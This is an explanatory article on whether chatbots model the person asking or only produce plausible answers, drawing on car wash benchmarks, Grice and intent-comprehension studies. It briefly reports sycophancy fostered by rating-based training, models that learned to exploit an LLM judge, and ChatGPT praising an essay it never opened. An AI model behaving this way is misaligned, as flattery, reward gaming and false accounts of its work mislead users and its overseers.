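# Whether Large Language Models Model the Person Asking or Only Give Plausible Answers

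## What separates an answer that fits the words from one that fits the asker?

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting how a given text will continue. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. People ask chatbots about recipes and tax forms, but also about themselves, such as why they keep quarrelling with a sister or whether to leave a job. The replies usually read well, but it is hard to tell whether the model has inferred anything about the person asking. It may only have produced a *plausible answer*, one that reads as sensible for the words asked, whether or not it is true or fits the asker. A *user model* is whatever a system holds about the person it is talking to, in its internal computations or in stored notes.

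### The car wash question

An answer can fit the words of a question but miss its purpose. In February 2026, a Mastodon user told Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, and asked whether he should walk or drive. All four recommended walking, as Jo (2026) recounts in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*. As a reply to the words, this is quite good, because walking 50 metres takes less than a minute and starting a car for it wastes fuel. But the car has to be at the car wash, which he left out because it was too obvious to mention.

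Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, ran the question more systematically for the software company Opper, forcing each model to choose between "walk" and "drive". On a single try, 42 chose "walk", the wrong answer. Over ten tries each, only five models were right every time (Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three of Google's Gemini models), while 33 were never right, among them GPT-5.2, every Llama and Mistral model, and every Claude model except Opus 4.6. Of 10,000 people given the same choice, 71.5% chose "drive".

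Some of the right answers were no better reasoned than the wrong ones. Perplexity's Sonar model first answered "drive" on the grounds that growing food to replace the calories burned by walking pollutes more than a 50-metre drive. In all ten repeats, it gave the same argument but concluded "walk".

Why does "walk" win? Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, took seven models whose weights anyone can download and read off the probability of each answer directly, while varying the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. Their score was

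$$s(d) = \log p(\text{walk}) - \log p(\text{drive}),$$

so a positive score favours walking. They then did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where nobody needs a car. If the need for the car settled the matter, the car wash curve would lie flat on the "drive" side at every distance. Instead it fell with distance in nearly the same shape as the coffee curve (correlations of 0.80 to 0.97), only shifted towards driving by a roughly constant amount: $s_{\text{wash}}(d) \approx s_{\text{coffee}}(d) + \delta$, with $\delta$ negative. In six of the seven models the shift was too small to matter at short range, and "drive" took over only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, got the question right, but its curve had the same shape. Its preference for walking was so weak, even for coffee ten metres away, that a small shift was enough. So the purpose did enter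 the calculation, as one more weight on a scale that the distance mostly tipped.

Newer models do better, though unevenly. In IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, research scientist Marina Danilevsky argued that the puzzle no longer works because models have learned it from the internet. That may be true of the exact wording, but some models still fail on puzzles of the same type. Li and colleagues tested July 2026 versions of ten models on new scenarios in which an object has to be at the destination. GPT-5.4 chose the right action in 47% of samples, while Claude Opus 4.6 did so in all or nearly all of them. When asked whether to walk across the street to get new tyres fitted to a car, the average model correctly chose "drive" 46% of the time.

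Models score lower on the harsher test in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026), which consists of 1,145 requests that rest on an impossible premise. The best of twelve models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap in 54.8% of them. The researchers selected requests that a strong model had already failed, so this figure doesn't estimate how often models make such errors in everyday use. The more useful finding is that models could often supply the missing fact when asked about it separately from the task. GLM-5.1 identified the problem but still went along with the request in 44% of items. Similarly, in a poll on Opper's site, Claude Opus 4.7 voted "walk", but its explanation concluded that you must drive.

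The latest models score close to or above people on related tests. SimpleBench, a set of everyday-reasoning and trick questions, lists 81.9% for Claude Fable and 83.7% for a human baseline of only nine participants, and its maintainers have withdrawn their claim that people beat every model. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) uses new questions that most people find easy. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on one try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeats and close variants. Most of the remaining errors involved reading images. A flat claim that models cannot see past the words would therefore be out of date, but they still do so unreliably.

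### How a chat model arrives at a reply

Developers build a chat model in stages. First they train it to predict the next *token* (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text, adjusting its internal weights after each prediction to make the actual next token more probable. This produces a system that continues text well. Then people compare or rate its replies, and the developers adjust the weights to make higher-scoring kinds of reply more likely, often using a second model trained to predict those judgments. Many developers also train the model on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code.

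Neither next-token prediction nor training on human ratings directly rewards a model for being right about the asker. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* argues that people judge a reply by what they want, while next-token training uses only what they type. Ratings add information about what people want, but raters are often grading replies to someone else's message. They can tell whether a reply is clear, kind and sensible, but usually not whether it is true of the person who wrote the message. Where raters prefer agreement, training on their ratings can also encourage *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.

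The weights stay fixed when someone uses the chatbot. The model receives the conversation, any standing instructions from the company that runs the service and, if the service keeps a memory, some notes from earlier chats. From these it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it and repeats the process. If the user corrects it, the correction becomes part of the conversation but, as Danilevsky explained to IBM, does not retrain the model. She compared search engines with doctors, who may know what a patient needs even when the patient does not. A chatbot has only the text it receives, and the text around a question can affect the answer considerably. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose "drive" in all 100 trials when a short reasoning template was its only instruction, but in between 0% and 30% of trials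 when the same template was part of a longer, product-style set of instructions.

### Four layers of one question

The car wash question leaves out one fact, which is the same for almost everyone with a dirty car. (After the question went viral, many of the people typing it presumably had no dirty car and wanted to see the chatbot fail.) Questions people ask about themselves leave out much more, and the missing facts differ from person to person.

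A hospital pharmacist with a half-finished application to a doctoral programme might ask, "Why do I keep putting off this application?" The *surface query* is the wording of her question, without the purpose behind it. A reply can answer the surface query well by explaining that people tend to put off tasks that feel vague or threatening, and by suggesting that she split the form into small pieces and work on it for ten minutes tonight. Nothing in that reply is wrong, but she was not looking for tips.

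Her *communicative intent* is what she is trying to do by sending the message, and the philosopher Paul Grice built his account of meaning on the recognition of such intentions. She wants a blunt opinion on whether her stalling means she doesn't really want the place. A reply that fits that intent would leave out the productivity advice and tell her that repeated delay on a form she chose herself does look like reluctance, and that she could let the deadline pass.

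This is candid, but it may be bad advice. Her *underlying goal*, the result she wants in her life or work, is to get off night shifts before her daughter starts school. The doctorate is one way to do that. A reply that served this goal would compare the application with alternatives, such as a daytime post at the same hospital, to see which would get her off nights sooner.

Even this reply doesn't address what she is thinking at eleven at night, which is that she is lazy, that she was lazy about her last exams too, and that a lazy person would fail in a doctorate. This is her *self-directed reasoning*, meaning her thinking about her own motives, choices, habits and doubts. Her conclusion depends on the step from "I delay" to "I am lazy", so a reply has to find that step and check it against what she has done. She filled in the rest of the form in one evening. She stops only at the personal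 statement, where she has to profess a passion for research that she does not feel.

Following her reasoning does not mean agreeing with it. People can be wrong about why they do things, so a reply that restated her theory in warmer words would match her thinking but could still be false.

No model could infer the night shifts from eight words. With nothing else to go on, a model can either guess based on what is common among people who write such sentences or ask. Chris Hay, also of IBM, thought that a chatbot that kept asking would "get annoying really quickly", which is a fair objection for questions about car washes. For a question like the pharmacist's, asking may be the only honest way to get past the first layer.

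### Correct, and correct for this person

"Walk" is plausible but wrong. To reach the correct answer, "drive", a model needs to know only about cars, not about the person asking. Most of what benchmarks count as understanding the user is inferring an unstated purpose that anybody could fill in.

Suppose a second person, a graphic designer applying for disability benefit, types the same eight words. He dreads describing his worst days to a stranger. "People put off tasks that threaten their picture of themselves" may be sound psychology and may even apply to both of them. "You stop where you have to claim a passion you do not feel" is true of her but not of him. Only the second, more specific kind of answer can be correct for one person in particular, but it is also riskier because it can be badly wrong.

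Asking the two of them whether they liked their answers will not show whether the answers fit them. People readily accept vague, general descriptions as accurate accounts of themselves, a tendency psychologists call the *Barnum effect*, so both might warmly approve of the general sentence. An answer can read well, please its recipient and be true of them in any combination.

A better check is to swap the askers. Collect answers from many people who asked the same thing, then see whether each answer fits its own asker better than it fits the others. Write $f(a, p)$ for how well answer $a$ fits person $p$ on whatever measure a study uses, and $a_i$ for the answer that the model gave to person $i$ out of $n$. The advantage of the right pairing over a random one is

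$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\Big[f(a_i,p_i) - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i} f(a_i,p_j)\Big].$$

If $D$ is near zero, the answers would have served strangers equally well, however high $f$ is.

The car wash research already uses a simpler form of the same idea. Li and colleagues paired each scenario with a near-identical one in which the hidden requirement no longer applies. In a car wash version, the asker would be going there to buy a gift card. A model that always chooses "drive" would score perfectly on the first kind without recognizing the requirement, so they took the rate of "drive"-type choices when the requirement is present and subtracted the rate when it is absent. Claude Opus 4.6 made that choice in 100% of samples when it was right and 18% when it was wrong, a difference of 0.82, compared with 0.87 for human raters. It ranked first of ten models on the ordinary questions, with a perfect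 score, but fourth on a score built from the pairs.

The comparison needs more care with people than with car washes. The swapped askers must have sent nearly the same words, or the test only detects that an answer about an application does not suit someone who asked about a sore knee. If the askers do the rating, they should not know which answer was written for them. An answer can also get a high $D$ by repeating what the person has just disclosed ("as a pharmacist, you..."), so the answer has to fit something the person did not say. Swapping within the same age group and profession is a stronger test than swapping with a random stranger, because it shows whether an answer captures the individual (*individuation*) or only the group.

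A tailored answer should also fit its asker better than a generic answer does. Let $a_0$ be the answer the model gives when it has only the question. The second comparison is then between $f(a_i,p_i)$ and $f(a_0,p_i)$. A model that makes bold, specific guesses about the asker can pass the comparison with strangers and fail this one, because its answers can fit their intended askers somewhat better than they fit anyone else but still worse than a cautious, general answer would.

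Researchers have studied this question using different kinds of evidence. Behavioural tests change the purpose or the person and record whether the reply changes. They can show that the output depends on the asker, but not how, and Li and colleagues expressly limit their claims to behaviour. Other researchers look inside the model by training a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a property such as the user's age from the model's *activations* (the numbers it computes while processing text), or by *steering*, which adds a chosen direction to those activations to see whether the behaviour changes. A probe can show that information about the user is present, and steering can show that changing it alters the reply, but the information may be a stereotype that is wrong about the actual user. Checking whether it is right requires comparing the model's output with what people report about their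 own aims and thoughts. Those reports are the best check available, but they are imperfect, since the pharmacist would have reported that she was lazy.

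## Does learning to predict text require a model of the person asking?

Text does not directly record what its writers wanted. Since 2020, researchers have argued over whether a model that learns only by predicting text could infer their purposes. Much of the argument goes back to Grice's account of meaning.

### What a listener adds to the words

Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, asked how telling someone a thing differs from merely getting them to believe it. If you show Mr X a photograph of another man being overfamiliar with Mrs X, he will draw his own conclusion whatever he thinks you intend, just as he would if he had found the photograph by accident. If you draw the scene instead, the drawing works only if Mr X realizes that you intend to inform him and aren't just doodling. For Grice, only the drawing means anything in the sense that matters for language. On his account, to mean something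 is, roughly, to intend to affect an audience partly by getting them to recognize that intention.

Grice did not count a speaker's further aims, such as getting the listener to act on what he is told, as part of what the speaker means. The pharmacist with the unfinished application wanted a blunt opinion, and that is part of what she meant. She also wanted to get off night shifts, but a listener could fully understand her, in Grice's sense, without knowing that.

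*Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975) examines how listeners work out what a speaker implies from what the speaker says. A driver beside a stopped car says he has run out of petrol, and a passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. Her remark would be pointless if she thought the garage was shut, so he takes her to imply that it may well be open. He relies on the conventional meaning of her words, the assumption that she is cooperating, the setting, his background knowledge and the belief that they share all this. A chatbot has the words and a great deal of background knowledge, but usually little of the setting, which can be needed to tell what someone means. In an example from Grice's earlier paper, a man at a fire calls for a "pump", and anyone who can see the fire knows he doesn't want a bicycle pump.

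### The octopus on the telegraph cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), applied a similar account of meaning to language models. They define meaning as a relation $M \subseteq E \times I$, a set of pairs $(e, i)$ in which $e$ is an expression and $i$ is a communicative intent that people can use $e$ to convey. They define understanding as recovering $i$ from $e$. They argue that a model trained only to predict strings has no way to learn how the two pair up, because its training data contains many examples of $e$ and none of $i$.

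In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and chat over an underwater telegraph cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it becomes very good at predicting B's replies, and one day it cuts the cable and takes B's place. It manages small talk, which only has to be coherent. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B got on with it. The octopus has no idea what a coconut is, but it replies "Cool idea, great job!", since B used to write that when A mentioned similar things. A may accept this, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. When a bear later chases A and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus cannot help her.

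The catapult reply is a good example of a plausible answer. It reads well and A likes it, but the octopus wrote it without any idea of what she had built. The bear example is less convincing now. When Bender and Koller gave A's predicament to GPT-2, a model from 2019, it replied "You're not going to get away with this!", and a chatbot today would do far better. That improvement doesn't by itself refute their argument, because they argued that the amount of text makes no difference.

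Bender and Koller applied the argument only to systems that learn from strings alone, though people often apply it more broadly. They allowed that a model could learn meaning from additional data to the extent that those data represent what speakers intended, such as dialogues with a record of whether they succeeded. Human ratings give chat models data of roughly this kind. How far the argument applies to a chatbot therefore depends on how much of the asker's intent the ratings reflect, and people who rate replies to strangers' messages often have to guess at that intent.

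In *Large language models have learned to use language*, Lupyan (2025) rejects Emily Bender and Alex Hanna's claim that models "only manipulate the form of language, with neither understanding nor communicative intent", and calls their label for such models, "stochastic parrots", an insult to people's intelligence. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), critics sometimes misread that label as a denial that models learn any internal structure, when its purpose is to warn against inferring understanding from fluency alone. That warning is hard to dispute, but *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) argues against a much stronger claim, that everything a model does comes down to which words and surface patterns occur together. Its evidence is a set of tasks resembling invented languages, where explanations that involve meaning account for the correct answers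 better than explanations that don't.

None of this settles whether a model understands the person. In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, Stone and Stojnić (2026) call meaning "a low bar". They argue that a chatbot's sentences have their ordinary meanings, and can be true or false, even if the chatbot has no intentions and no grasp of the user's mind.

The most exact reply to the octopus argument borrows from Grice. After "I have two cats", people seldom write "I don't have a cat", which contradicts it, or "I have a cat", which adds nothing. They might well write "One is orange". What follows what in a text therefore depends partly on what the sentences mean. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, proved that if all writers followed Grice's principles, the probabilities of a perfect language model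 would reveal whether one sentence entails another, that is, guarantees its truth. Their test for whether $x$ entails $y$ is

$$\hat{E}(x,y) = \log p(xy) - \log p(x\,\text{end}) - \log p(yy) + \log p(y\,\text{end}),$$

where "end" marks the end of a text. It compares how redundant $y$ is after $x$ with how redundant $y$ is after itself. A score near zero means that the two are about equally redundant, so $x$ entails $y$.

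Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, applied the test to real models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2. The scores distinguished entailment from its absence better than chance, and on the broad datasets, models that were better at predicting text also did better at this. But the scores mostly pointed in the opposite direction from the one the theory predicts, because entailed sentences were more likely to come next than it assumes. The reason seems to be that real people repeat themselves, for instance when they explain something. In samples from six sources, including books, news and reviews, between 0.2% and 1.9% of sentences were entailed by the ones just before them, far more than the theory allows. So text does carry information about meaning, but anyone who relied on the theory's assumptions about how people write would have interpreted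 most of it the wrong way round.

### Why predicting a writer rewards inferring one

Entailment is a relation between sentences, and it is still some way from what a particular writer is after. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, made the case that prediction reaches that far. He pictures the writing of a text as three steps:

$$(B, D) \sim p_{\text{agent}}, \qquad I \sim p(I \mid B, D), \qquad U \sim p(U \mid I).$$

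A person with certain beliefs and desires forms an intention that suits them and writes a text to carry it out. The model receives only the text. But the opening of a document is evidence about the writer's beliefs, desires and intention, and these constrain how the document continues. If a text begins by discussing the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient, a model predicts the next sentence better if it can infer what else someone who believes that is likely to believe.

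Andreas tested the idea on an encyclopedia he made up. A third of its authors believed one set of propositions, a third believed another, and a third believed both sets, even where they contradicted each other. He trained a small neural network to predict the text of 10,000 articles that weren't labeled by author. A probe that read the network's internal state at the fifth token identified the type of author in 98% of new articles. This information affected what the network wrote: when he set the starting state to the average for one type of author, it produced that type's propositions 89% of the time.

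Andreas found similar results in work on real text. In a 2017 experiment by Alec Radford and colleagues, a model learned from 82 million Amazon reviews without seeing any star ratings. One unit in the model predicted whether a review was favourable with 92% accuracy, and fixing that unit high or low made the model write praise or complaints. Andreas claimed only that models "sometimes" infer "approximate, partial" versions of a writer's state. He warned that the evidence covers only narrow aspects of belief and intention, and that systems learning hidden variables without supervision often arrive at wrong values. Later work with probes also suggests that models infer a writer's state, even without chat training. In *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (2026) could read from such models whether a sender wanted recognition or evaluation.

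Does prediction *require* any of this? Strictly, no. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) describes the model's output as a mixture over the unstated conditions a speaker might be in. Written out, with $c$ for the conversation so far, $u$ for the next utterance and $z$ for the speaker's emotions, beliefs and goals, that is

$$p(u \mid c) = \int p(u \mid c, z)\, p(z \mid c)\, dz.$$

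Text-prediction training checks only the left-hand side, so a gigantic table of conversations and continuations would pass just as well as a system that estimated $z$. Bender and Koller pointed out that such a table would need infinitely many entries, because people keep having new things to say, and they took this as a reason why the octopus would eventually fail. The same fact supports Andreas's argument, because if a model can't memorize every conversation, tracking the writer is a more compact way to predict, and training rewards whatever predicts well.

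Andreas's model infers the writer of the text it is continuing, but a chatbot conversation has two writers. Knowing the asker's goals helps a model predict the asker's next message, but it helps predict the reply only to the extent that the people who wrote replies in the training text responded to those goals. If forum users gave the same ten-minute-timer advice to everyone who was putting off an application, then that advice is the correct prediction for the pharmacist too.

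Some of the recent restatements are about the side that replies, and they usually use the word *persona*. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines it as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents, and notes that inferring them can make the speaker's text easier to predict. The Persona Selection Model, a 2026 proposal by Marks, Lindsey and Olah that *R²A* (2026) summarizes, holds that text prediction equips a model to simulate many personas, and that later training and the conversation shape the one it expresses. That persona is the assistant's, so a chatbot could have a stable one without modeling the person it is talking to. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models* treats that person's goals as something a conversation can reveal, but their personality as largely independent of the conversation.

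Predicting what someone would say also differs from producing something that sounds right. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), models had to predict the next turn in real human conversations. Rewarding them when another language model judged their answers favorably did not improve their predictions of what people said next. Instead, they learned to exploit the judge, and did so more when they could reason before answering.

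### Predicting what people do and knowing what they want

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Inversion Problem* that predicting the asker accurately would not by itself reveal what the asker wants. They imagine a "smart" pantry that tracks what you eat and keeps the kitchen stocked. You have a weakness for Doritos, which you manage by buying only small bags. Because you finish every bag, the pantry orders larger ones. It predicts accurately what you will eat, but you wanted help eating less.

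They call this an *inversion problem*. The goal depends on a mental state that the data do not record, so someone has to work backwards from behaviour to the state. A submarine crew similarly works out distance from sonar echo times, using physics that relates the two given the water's temperature, pressure and salinity. Without that physics, more echoes would not help. More data on behaviour will likewise not reveal what people want without a theory of how mental states produce behaviour.

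Kleinberg and colleagues' main real-world case is an audit of Facebook. The news feed ranked posts lower when they came from friends of another race (in the United States) or religion (in India). Yet when asked how much they wanted to see particular posts, users valued those from friends inside and outside their own group about equally. Facebook's friend suggestions did not show the same pattern. Kleinberg and colleagues' explanation is that people choose friends deliberately, whereas the feed had learned from their scrolling, which they do without much thought.

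This argument is compatible with Andreas's, though the two seem to contradict each other directly. Training on prediction rewards inferring a mental state only where that state changes what comes next. In the pantry example, tracking your craving would help predict what you ate, but tracking your regret would not, because the regret never changed what you ate. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same danger in AI assistants. A student who gets ChatGPT to do her homework leaves plenty of evidence that she wants it done and very little that she wants to learn the subject.

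Language models have one advantage over the pantry because they learn from text in which people write about their regrets. Kleinberg and colleagues recommend combining data on impulsive behaviour with data on more deliberate behaviour, and a large body of text contains plenty of both, such as angry posts and the apologies that follow them. But this mostly teaches a model how regret works in people generally, rather than what the person asking regrets. The same limit applies to their suggestion of surveying a small sample about what they really want and extending the results to similar people. In their example, 50-year-olds deeply regret eating Doritos and teenage athletes mostly don't. A pantry that followed this rule would do better on average, but it would be wrong for any 50-year-old who doesn't regret eating them.

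### Why a generic answer can be the best bet

Even a system that inferred intent as well as the words allow would often give a generic reply, because a vague answer can be the cooperative one when there isn't enough evidence for a specific one. In Grice's example, a friend is asked where somebody lives and answers "Somewhere in the South of France". The answer is vaguer than the asker needs, but the friend doesn't know the town and would have to make one up.

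Expected value makes this precise. The value of a reply $r$ to the words $w$ is its value under each possible intent $i$, weighted by how probable that intent is given the words:

$$V(r) = \sum_i P(i \mid w)\, v(r, i).$$

Take "Should I quit my job?", and suppose that half the people who type it want reassurance, 30% want someone to test their reasoning, and 20% want practical steps. A reply that matches the intent is worth 1 and a mismatched one 0.2. A hedged reply, with a little of everything, is worth 0.65 to everybody. (The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on their exact values.)

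| Reply | Wants reassurance (0.5) | Wants a test (0.3) | Wants steps (0.2) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reassure | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| Test the reasoning | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.44 |
| Give steps | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.36 |
| Hedge | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The hedged reply has the highest expected value, although nobody in the table likes it best. If the likeliest intent has probability $p$, the reply that matches it has an expected value of $p + 0.2(1-p) = 0.2 + 0.8p$, which exceeds the hedge's 0.65 only when $p$ is above 0.5625. This threshold rises with the harm a wrong guess can do. If a mismatched reply were worth −1, because cheerful encouragement to resign can leave someone unable to pay their rent, $p$ would have to be above 0.825.

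Suppose the person also writes that all their friends think they are mad, and that people who want reassurance are three times as likely to write this as the others. The odds that the person wants reassurance rise from even to three to one, a probability of 0.75. Reassuring is now worth $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.75 = 0.80$, which is more than the hedge.

The model could also ask a short question to find out the intent. If the question reveals the intent, and the delay and irritation lower the value of the exchange by 0.1, asking and then giving the matching reply scores 0.9, which is higher than hedging or guessing from the cue. Asking remains the best choice until the probability of one intent exceeds 0.875. The car wash question is well past that point, but asking will often be the best choice for questions about a person's own life, provided that developers can train a model to do it at the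 right moments.

This assumes that people know what they want from the conversation. Grice noticed that when you ask a philosopher what an obscure passage in his own work means, the answer can be more like a decision than a memory. Someone wondering about quitting may likewise make up their mind only when asked. Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (*Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, 2025) propose that algorithms act as "thought partners" that help people towards views they would hold on reflection. The calculation also depends on what $v$ measures. If $v$ measures how much people like a reply, the best choice is the one they will like, whether or not it is true of them.

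A generic reply doesn't prove that a model cannot infer intent. A system that had correctly estimated the probabilities of three possible intents as 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would hedge, but a system with no representation of intent could give the same reply word for word if its raters had happened to favour hedged answers.

Good replies on average don't prove that a model can infer intent, either. Suppose the remark about friends appears in 60% of messages from people who want reassurance and in 20% of the rest. A system that used the cue perfectly would reassure when it appeared, hedge when it didn't, and average 0.71. A system that always hedged would average 0.65, and a satisfaction survey could easily fail to detect the difference. If 90% of askers wanted reassurance, a system that reassured everyone would average 0.92 without distinguishing one asker from another.

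Stone and Stojnić discuss a similar case. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg sent ChatGPT a link to one of her essays, and it praised her "unflinching emotional clarity" without opening the essay. Most writers would welcome that praise, and it would have suited nearly any of them.

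## Can models recover the same purpose from different wordings?

Replies to carefully varied prompts can show whether a model worked out what the asker wanted, which a single reply rarely does. The answers should match when someone asks for the same thing in two ways, and differ when someone asks for a different thing in almost the same words.

### A definition of intent comprehension

In *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, Nadav Kunievsky and James Evans of the University of Chicago turn this idea into a definition. Let $\tau(p)$ be the purpose behind a prompt $p$, and let $\pi(\cdot \mid p)$ be the model's probabilities for all possible responses to it. The model comprehends intent if every pair of prompts meets two conditions:

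$$\text{Consistency: if } \tau(p_i) = \tau(p_j), \text{ then } \pi(\cdot \mid p_i) = \pi(\cdot \mid p_j).$$

$$\text{Sensitivity: if } \tau(p_i) \neq \tau(p_j), \text{ then } \pi(\cdot \mid p_i) \neq \pi(\cdot \mid p_j).$$

The definition compares probabilities rather than single replies because a chatbot picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same prompt differently.

Taken literally, the requirement that prompts with the same purpose produce the same distribution of responses is too strict. A model would fail if a rewording made it slightly more likely to write "three" instead of "3". Kunievsky and Evans therefore let an evaluator reduce each response to what matters about it, such as a number or a verdict. The distributions of these values must be within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of each other when the purpose is the same and more than $\varepsilon$ apart when it differs.

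Their "intent" is also narrower than communicative intent, because it covers only what the user wants the model to say. Suppose one person asks whether a fair coin will land heads, and another asks whether a random number between −1 and 1 is positive. If both want a 1 for yes and a 0 for no, they have the same intent under this definition, since both should get a 1 half the time. Kunievsky and Evans write that two prompts share an intent if they reliably produce the same outputs from the model. That would make the test circular, because any model would pass if its own outputs determined which prompts shared an intent. In practice, they avoid this by having an outside judge compare the prompts.

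### A pass and two failures

The lay summary of *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* describes a traveller trying to reach Terminal B quickly. Suppose the airport has a fast train and a slower, pleasant walkway through an art display. The table gives invented figures for how often three models recommend the train.

| Prompt | Purpose | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the fastest way to Terminal B? | Speed | 90% | 90% | 50% |
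| I'm late for my flight, how do I get to Terminal B? | Speed | 90% | 30% | 50% |
| What is the nicest way to Terminal B? | Pleasure | 10% | 90% | 50% |

Model A meets both conditions. Model B fails both because it treats the first and third prompts alike, based on their shared sentence pattern, and doesn't help the traveller who is late. Model C is perfectly consistent but fails on sensitivity because it picks a route at random, whatever the traveller wants.

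To measure degrees of success, Kunievsky and Evans split the variance of the responses' values $v$ into three parts, where $I$ is the intent:

$$\mathrm{Var}(v) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_I\big(E[v \mid I]\big)}_{\text{purpose (IS)}} + \underbrace{E_I\big[\mathrm{Var}_{p \mid I}(E[v \mid p])\big]}_{\text{wording (AS)}} + \underbrace{E\big[\mathrm{Var}(v \mid p)\big]}_{\text{remainder (MU)}}.$$

Dividing these by the total gives shares that add up to 100%. The remainder is the variation between repeated answers to one prompt. If the two purposes count equally, purpose accounts for 64% of the variation in Model A's answers, wording for 0% and the remainder for 36%. The corresponding shares are 12%, 24% and 64% for Model B, and 0%, 0% and 100% for Model C.

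Kunievsky and Evans combine the shares into an Intent Comprehension Index, which simplifies to $2\,\mathrm{IS}/(1+\mathrm{IS}+\mathrm{AS})$. The index is 0.78 for Model A, 0.18 for Model B and 0 for Model C.

### What the variance test found

The main experiment used 24 estimation questions in each of five areas: health, personal finance, transport, logistics and social planning. One question asks how many kilocalories an adult burns in an hour of a given activity. Using "walking", "running" or one of ten other activities gave twelve intents. GPT-4.1 reworded each question by translating it through two other languages and back into English, then discarded versions whose meaning had changed. The researchers kept the ten most varied versions and collected 25 answers to every combination, nearly 1.8 million in all. Two people checked a sample of the rewordings. One judged that 95% preserved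 the intent, and the other 91%.

In the two smallest models, Llama 3B and 8B (3 and 8 billion adjustable weights), purpose accounted for about 20% of the variation, and most of the rest fell into the remainder. In Gemma 12B, Gemma 27B and Llama 70B, purpose accounted for around 50%, but these larger models were also more sensitive to wording. Gemma 12B came close to Llama 70B on the overall index. The model most responsive to purpose also varied by subject. It was Llama 70B in health and transport, and Gemma 27B in the other three areas.

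The differences are bigger on individual questions. When asked how long people wait for buses, parcels, doctors and so on, Llama 70B gave clearly different estimates for each, and purpose explained 76% of the variation. When Gemma 27B was asked how many hours a month a city's social planning department spends coordinating events, wording explained 69% of the variation in its answers. Some wordings produced estimates of around 40 hours and others mostly above 100, although all asked for the same figure.

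The purposes in this experiment differ only in a noun, so a model can meet the sensitivity condition by distinguishing running from walking. Kunievsky and Evans kept the rest of the question fixed so that no other cue could explain a change in the answer, but a change of subject is about the easiest change of purpose to detect. The results also depend on which nouns the researchers compare. When they asked how many bicycles cross a bridge per hour, purpose explained only 3% of the variation in Llama 3B's answers. The twelve time periods they compared included both "weekdays" and "schooldays", so even a perfect model would have given some similar answers.

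These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the evidence on newer ones is mixed. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, none newer than GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3, on factual and mathematical questions. Rewording switched the answers to up to 23% of questions between right and wrong, but the switches in each direction mostly cancelled out, so overall accuracy usually changed by no more than five percentage points. *FormInv* (2026) reports consistency on reworded theorems ranging from 54.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 83.5% for DeepSeek V3.

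Some of models' apparent sensitivity to wording comes from how their answers are scored. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, found that rigid answer matching often marks correct answers wrong for using a synonym, and that modern models are less sensitive to wording than many researchers had believed. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) also found no reliable change in four models' overall choices across 262 reworded prompts. But that result is an average, and Faghih and colleagues' work shows that averages can hide a lot of variation.

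### Choosing the purpose from a list

A more direct test is to ask the model what the purpose is. In *IntentGrasp*, Yin, Li and Carenini (2026) built such a test from 49 existing datasets covering 12 areas, including everyday requests, customer support, teaching, toxic speech and academic writing. They rewrote about 2,000 terse labels as full statements, so that "uses", for example, became "To use data, methods, etc., from the cited paper." They also turned every example into a multiple-choice question. In a typical item, the model reads a passage that cites another paper and picks the writer's reason for citing it from up to ten options. More than one option can be correct, so answers are scored with F1, which penalizes both missed answers and wrong extra ones.

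The full test has 12,909 items, and a harder selection, the Gem Set, has 470. Yin and colleagues also fine-tuned two small Qwen models on 262,759 examples with the correct answers.

| Model | Full test | Gem Set |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.7% | 21.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57.3% | 16.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.4% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.7% | 11.7% |
| Qwen3-4B before fine-tuning | 38.1% | 3.6% |
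| Qwen3-4B after fine-tuning | 70.5% | 32.5% |

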